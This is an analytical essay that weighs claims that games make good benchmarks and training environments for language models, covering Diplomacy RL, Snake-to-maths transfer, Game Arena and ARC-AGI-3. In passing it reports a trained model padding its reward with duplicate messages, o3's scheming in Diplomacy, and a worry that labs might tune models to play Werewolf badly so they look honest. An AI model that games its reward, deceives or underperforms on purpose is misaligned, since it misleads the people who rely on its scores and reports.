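Two documents probably describe the same training. One is the paper by Yan and colleagues, who don't test for transfer. The other is Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, the notes that accompany a downloadable version of the trained model. The team used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that scored well. Qwen3 played France in groups of 16 games with the same starting conditions. If a group averaged five points and one game earned seven, training made the choices in that game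 more likely.

The model being trained earned one point for each supply centre it gained and lost one for each centre it lost. It also earned a smaller bonus each phase for holding more than the starting three centres, and 0.02 points for each message it sent during a movement phase. It played against six copies of Grok 4 Fast. The run took 95 hours in December 2025, covered 3,184 games, and stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates. Yan and colleagues put the overall cost of training at about $30,000.

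The average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, but the average number of centres rose only from 3.93 to 4.87. Even by a generous estimate, the extra centres account for less than three of the 4.8 extra points. Much of the rest probably came from sending more messages and avoiding penalties for faulty commands. Yan and colleagues found that the model had learned to send duplicate messages, which earned points. It also started writing duplicate diary entries, though these earned nothing. The model did not improve in a second training run, where it never learned to use the command that ends a phase.

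This suggests that the transfer may have come from practice at working through a long task by issuing the right commands. Tau2 and AssetOpsBench both require that skill, and Qwen3 had just practised it for thousands of games. Duffy instead credits Diplomacy with teaching a model to track context, handle shifting priorities and communicate strategically. Training another copy for equally long on a tedious task with similar commands and no negotiation would be a useful control. If that copy improved as much, there would be no reason to credit Diplomacy in particular.

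Arcee chose to train its Trinity models in the environment, which shows that another lab expects such training to help. Duffy gives no before-and-after scores for the models.

### Snake and mathematics

Duffy also relies on work by a PhD student at Rice University, who he said was collaborating with his company. Duffy told Shipper that training vision models on games had improved their maths more than training them on maths had. In that study, *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on Snake, in which a player steers a growing snake towards apples, and on a puzzle about rotated objects. They then tested it on three sets of maths problems with pictures.

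| Training | Average maths score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 47.7 |
| Snake, without advice on how to reason | 48.0 |
| Snake, with advice | 49.4 |
| Snake and rotation, with advice | 50.6 |
| Maths problems (MM-Eureka, the best maths-trained model) | 50.1 |

Duffy's summary is correct about the best maths-trained model only for the model trained on both games, which scored half a point higher. The model trained on Snake alone beat several other maths-trained models. The gains were much larger on questions about scenes made of blocks, where training on Snake raised the average from 54.9% to 82.6%, although MM-Eureka also reached 79.3%.

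Xie and colleagues ran the sort of controls that Duffy's essay lacks. When they rewarded the model for matching randomly chosen moves in Snake, its average score across maths, geometry and block scenes barely rose, from 49.1% to 49.4%. When they rewarded it for matching the correct moves, the average reached 62.3%. Extra training alone therefore wasn't enough, and the model had to learn something about playing Snake well.

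Most of the maths gain depended on the advice given to the model, such as to calculate its distance from the nearest apple on a grid. Duffy mentioned this on the podcast. Without the advice, training on Snake raised the maths score by only 0.3 points. The model also trained on 36,000 saved positions rather than whole games, and earned a reward for naming the best and worst next moves, so its training material was a set of fixed questions with an answer key.

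## How did others respond, and do other game benchmarks bear him out?

AI Diplomacy grew out of an exchange on X in early 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, wrote that he liked the idea of evaluating language models by having them play games against each other instead of using fixed evaluations. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had helped build Meta's Diplomacy-playing system Cicero, said he would love to see the leading models play Diplomacy together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, approved of the idea, and Duffy then built AI Diplomacy.

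Others were already using games to test language models. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *AGI as the Best Gamer*, described SnakeBench, in which language models play a two-player version of Snake. The strongest reasoning models of the time performed best. In April 2025, two months before Duffy made his case, *ZeroSumEval* (2025) made its core argument, that contests between models "naturally scale and resist saturation". Researchers in Singapore and at IBM built TextArena, where models compete at more than two dozen text games, according to IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* In the coaching essay that Every published, Duffy says TextArena helped pioneer the approach.

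### Interest in the show and interest in the argument

Much of the attention went to the spectacle. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) said in its headline that ChatGPT had won "a battle for world domination through lies, deception". Tech Newsday's *Artificial Intellience Models Play Global Conflict and Diplomacy* (2025), however, contrasted the project with standard benchmarks and called Diplomacy an ideal environment for evaluating how AI makes decisions and manipulates others.

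Michael Reilly, who introduced Duffy's essay on how he built the game, called the response from readers and AI researchers "fantastic". The public comments are friendly. On Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, one reader wanted to see the models play Civilization next, and another asked how they would do against a person. A Diplomacy fan thought the game would make an "incredible benchmark/arena for alignment and reasoning", and liked that he could play against AI without ruining any friendships. Duffy's cofounder Tyler Marques posted the stream on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where it got two points and one outside comment, according to the mirror site frontpage. The commenter had rooted for Claude throughout without knowing why, and found the music distracting.

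Duffy has few named critics. The clearest scepticism comes from Lacort and Alfaro, in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, an article for the technology site Xataka On. They call the experiment a technological Rorschach test and argue that people see betrayal where there is "only parameter optimization". This is a fair warning about the word "personality", but it does little to undermine the benchmark, because an observer can count broken promises without deciding what, if anything, the model meant by them. Lacort and Alfaro also seem to read their own ideas into the results. Although Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the same part of California, the two writers attribute Claude's pacifism to Anthropic's safety principles and o3's scheming to the ruthless efficiency of Silicon Valley.

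Other papers have begun to cite the Diplomacy paper, including *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) and *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark in which models negotiate over trade. These citations show that researchers found the work relevant, but not that they agree games should replace exams. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticizes many studies of language models in the game for concentrating on who wins and neglecting the negotiation. That criticism applies more to Duffy's Game Score than to his work on promises.

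### Google's Game Arena

The biggest endorsement of the idea came from Google, though it didn't mention Duffy. In August 2025 it opened Game Arena on Kaggle, its site for data-science competitions. Google gave similar reasons: games have clear winners, they get harder as the opponents improve, and people can read the reasoning a model writes while it plays. Google also publishes the harnesses, so outsiders can check how it presents each game to the models.

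Google's game benchmark started with chess. o3, which also led Duffy's results, won a knockout exhibition among eight models. A knockout is a poor measure because one bad match eliminates a player, so Google bases its ranking on an all-play-all in which each model plays every other many times. Google had promised over a hundred matches per pair, but the organisers' statement in Chessdom gives "40+" for the first ranking. If two equally good models play 40 games without draws, one of them will win by 24–16 or more about 27% of the time, and a 24–16 score corresponds to an Elo gap of about 70 points. Combining results against all opponents reduces this error, but separating closely ranked models still takes many games.

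In February 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves among them through conversation. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Oran Kelly (2026) argues that these games are closer to real decisions than chess is because players don't have all the information. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Kelly calls the platform independent, but he works for Google DeepMind, and Google owns Kaggle. The open harnesses do make favouritism easier to detect. The rankings predate today's leading models.

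Some programmers in a Hacker News thread started by salkahfi (2026) worried about Werewolf because a developer that wants to top the ranking has to make its model better at lying. One commenter instead expected labs to train a model to play Werewolf badly so that they could advertise it as honest. Kelly thinks the game lets researchers study deception, and how well models detect it, without anyone getting hurt. That holds as long as developers use Werewolf only for testing. Duffy also wants to use games for training, so the worry is more serious for his project than for Google's.

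### A game benchmark that lasted six months

ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence on whether games stay useful as benchmarks for longer than exams. The nonprofit ARC Prize invents its turn-based games and gives no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Models therefore have to play efficiently as well as finish.

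Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games.

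ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made entirely of unfamiliar games, went from nearly impossible to saturated in about six months, which counts against the simple version of Duffy's argument. He could reply that it lacks the "evolutionary" quality he describes, because it has no opponents that improve. I think that reply is right, but it implies that single-player games have no special protection from saturation.

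ARC-AGI-3 supports Duffy much better on what people can learn by watching, because its replays are the "tape" he says coaches need. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and developers could learn almost nothing from those scores about what to fix. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays along with the models' reasoning and could see where a model formed a correct hypothesis and then abandoned it. In one common failure, a model understood the immediate effect of an action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked. Astra's replays show it planning several moves ahead by keeping notes in a compact algebra of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

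### Is it the model's score or the harness's?

Astra got its 99.9% with a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. ARC Prize ran the same private games both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Harness that keeps the reasoning (%) |
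|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Effort hardly affects the score when the reasoning is kept, but without it the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort. Anyone who saw only the standard results would therefore conclude that effort matters enormously. Opus 5 shows a similar jump, from 30.2% in ARC Prize's test to nearly 100% in Strands Agents' own harness, as reported in the company's *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, though the two tests may have used different games.

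Harnesses affect exams too, but they affect games more. A model that answers a question in one reply doesn't have to keep track of earlier moves. In a long game, whoever builds the harness has to decide what the model remembers, how it sees the board and what happens when it makes an illegal move.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The first comes from a standard harness that gives every company's model the same conditions, and the second shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Customers probably care more about the second, though researchers comparing models may prefer the first. ARC Prize is also wary of harnesses built for one test, because a high score may then reflect the builder's understanding of the games.

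Wording can matter as much as memory. *MEMO* (2026) tested models on Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker with three cards, using five prompts that gave the same rules in different styles. One addressed the model as a gladiator, another as a spy, and another offered spiritual enlightenment. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which works like this when there are no ties:

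tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four models make six pairs. If two adjacent models swap places, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A tau of 0 means you can't predict one ranking from the other. Some style changes reshuffled the rankings, even though they gave the models no new information. This weakens the case for games as benchmarks more than Duffy's finding that aggressive instructions help, because his prompts gave the models different advice.

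*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) offers a partial remedy. The researchers used software to optimise the prompts, which raised average scores and made scores vary less across models and games. Testers could also run each model with several prompts and publish the full range of scores.

### Does skill at a game mean anything else?

Sawtell-Rickson likes games as tests but points out that many useful tasks, such as finding cancer cells in a scan, don't resemble games. He also doubts that games escape saturation completely, because players have less room to improve as they approach the best possible strategy.

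The modular harness study is the best reply to the worry about narrowness. It compared eight models' results in games with their scores on 20 established benchmarks and found positive correlations. Success at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, correlated strongly with success at maths and coding. But with eight models, two unrelated tests will show a correlation stronger than 0.7 in one direction or the other about 5% of the time, and comparing several games with 20 benchmarks creates many opportunities for such coincidences. I trust the general pattern more than the result for any one game.

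Even a real correlation doesn't show that a game measures the skill it is said to test. Duffy presents Diplomacy as a test of negotiation. Cicero played it at a human level in 2022, but Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this was mainly due to better strategy, not communication. To measure negotiation, a tester would have to study the players' messages as well as who won.

Some programmers in the Hacker News thread asked why anyone should care how well a language model plays chess when it could write a chess engine instead. Others answered that schools ban calculators in some exams for a good reason. A member of the team behind SWE-bench, the software-repair test that Duffy had praised, called games "a good way to benchmark models" and described a compromise called CodeClash, in which models write programs that play each other. His support carries some weight because he helped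 make a successful static test, although he was also promoting his own game benchmark.

### Luck and cost

Having models write programs to play the games doesn't get rid of luck. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) ran such programs with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a game's chance events. Scores varied a lot in the number puzzle 2048 and the jumping game Doodle Jump, but much less in Minesweeper. Luck is an even bigger problem in poker, where one commenter in the Hacker News thread thought it would take several hundred thousand hands to say confidently which of two players is better.

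*AtariBench* (2026) reports an effect of prompting that could easily be luck. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that avoiding bombs was its top priority in the shooting game Phoenix, its average score rose from 177.9 to 195.4. They took this as a sign that a small change of prompt can alter both behaviour and score. But individual scores had a standard deviation of 106.6 over 30 runs. If the new prompt had as many runs and a similar spread, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. The researchers now stop every game after 30 seconds, which reduces the variation and the reward for just staying alive, but also means the benchmark doesn't test how a model would play later in the game.

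Running enough games gets expensive. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on Astra's best result with the standard harness, and about $19,000 on the 99.9% result. It paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted. Contests between machines need many more repeats than a puzzle set, because the opponents vary too.

### Games that models already know

Google partly justifies games by saying that static tests can't show whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Chess is an odd first choice for avoiding this, because the internet is full of chess games and advice. Diplomacy has a smaller literature, but fans have posted decades of strategy articles in online collections, and *TradeWar* cites an essay by the game's inventor from one of them. A model may well have read about France's best openings, but in full-press Diplomacy it must also negotiate with six opponents whose promises it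 can't have read in advance, so memory helps less than it would on a test whose answers have leaked.

A more thorough answer is to invent new games. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 474 games, chosen from over 2,000 that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 proposed. The researchers removed games that the models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, and games on which the models' results differed suspiciously. This deals with memorised strategies, but the filter also removed the hardest games, which might have stayed useful longest. ARC-AGI-3 also had new games but still saturated.

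### What Epoch AI would test instead

Several researchers who favour games want to use them alongside static tests. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which presents a set of dialogue games called clembench, cites a comparison by Momentè and colleagues. They found that games distinguish between models more finely than static tests do, and recommended combining the two.

Epoch AI takes a similarly broad view. In May 2026 it suggested testing models on card games such as Magic: The Gathering, which require a lot of strategy and tactics but little vision. It would have a model play many games in a row, because people get good at a game by playing it repeatedly. At the time, it thought the evidence suggested that AI couldn't improve this way, but called that evidence "surprisingly patchy". Astra has since shown that a model can learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people, at least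 when the rules are fixed and it has no opponent.

Epoch AI also suggests entering AI work in contests that people already judge, such as short-story competitions and best-paper awards at conferences. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and the process went smoothly. These tests would be slow and messy, but nobody would have to write a new answer key.

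Its other proposal, the most direct alternative to Duffy's, is to use tasks that have no known best answer but are easy to score. One example is making a numerical program run faster, which a benchmark called AlgoTune measures. Like a contest between models, such a test can leave room for improvement after AI has overtaken people. Unlike an Elo rating, the score doesn't depend on which other models take part. If last year's model doubled a program's speed and this year's triples it on the same computer, the new model is better at the task.
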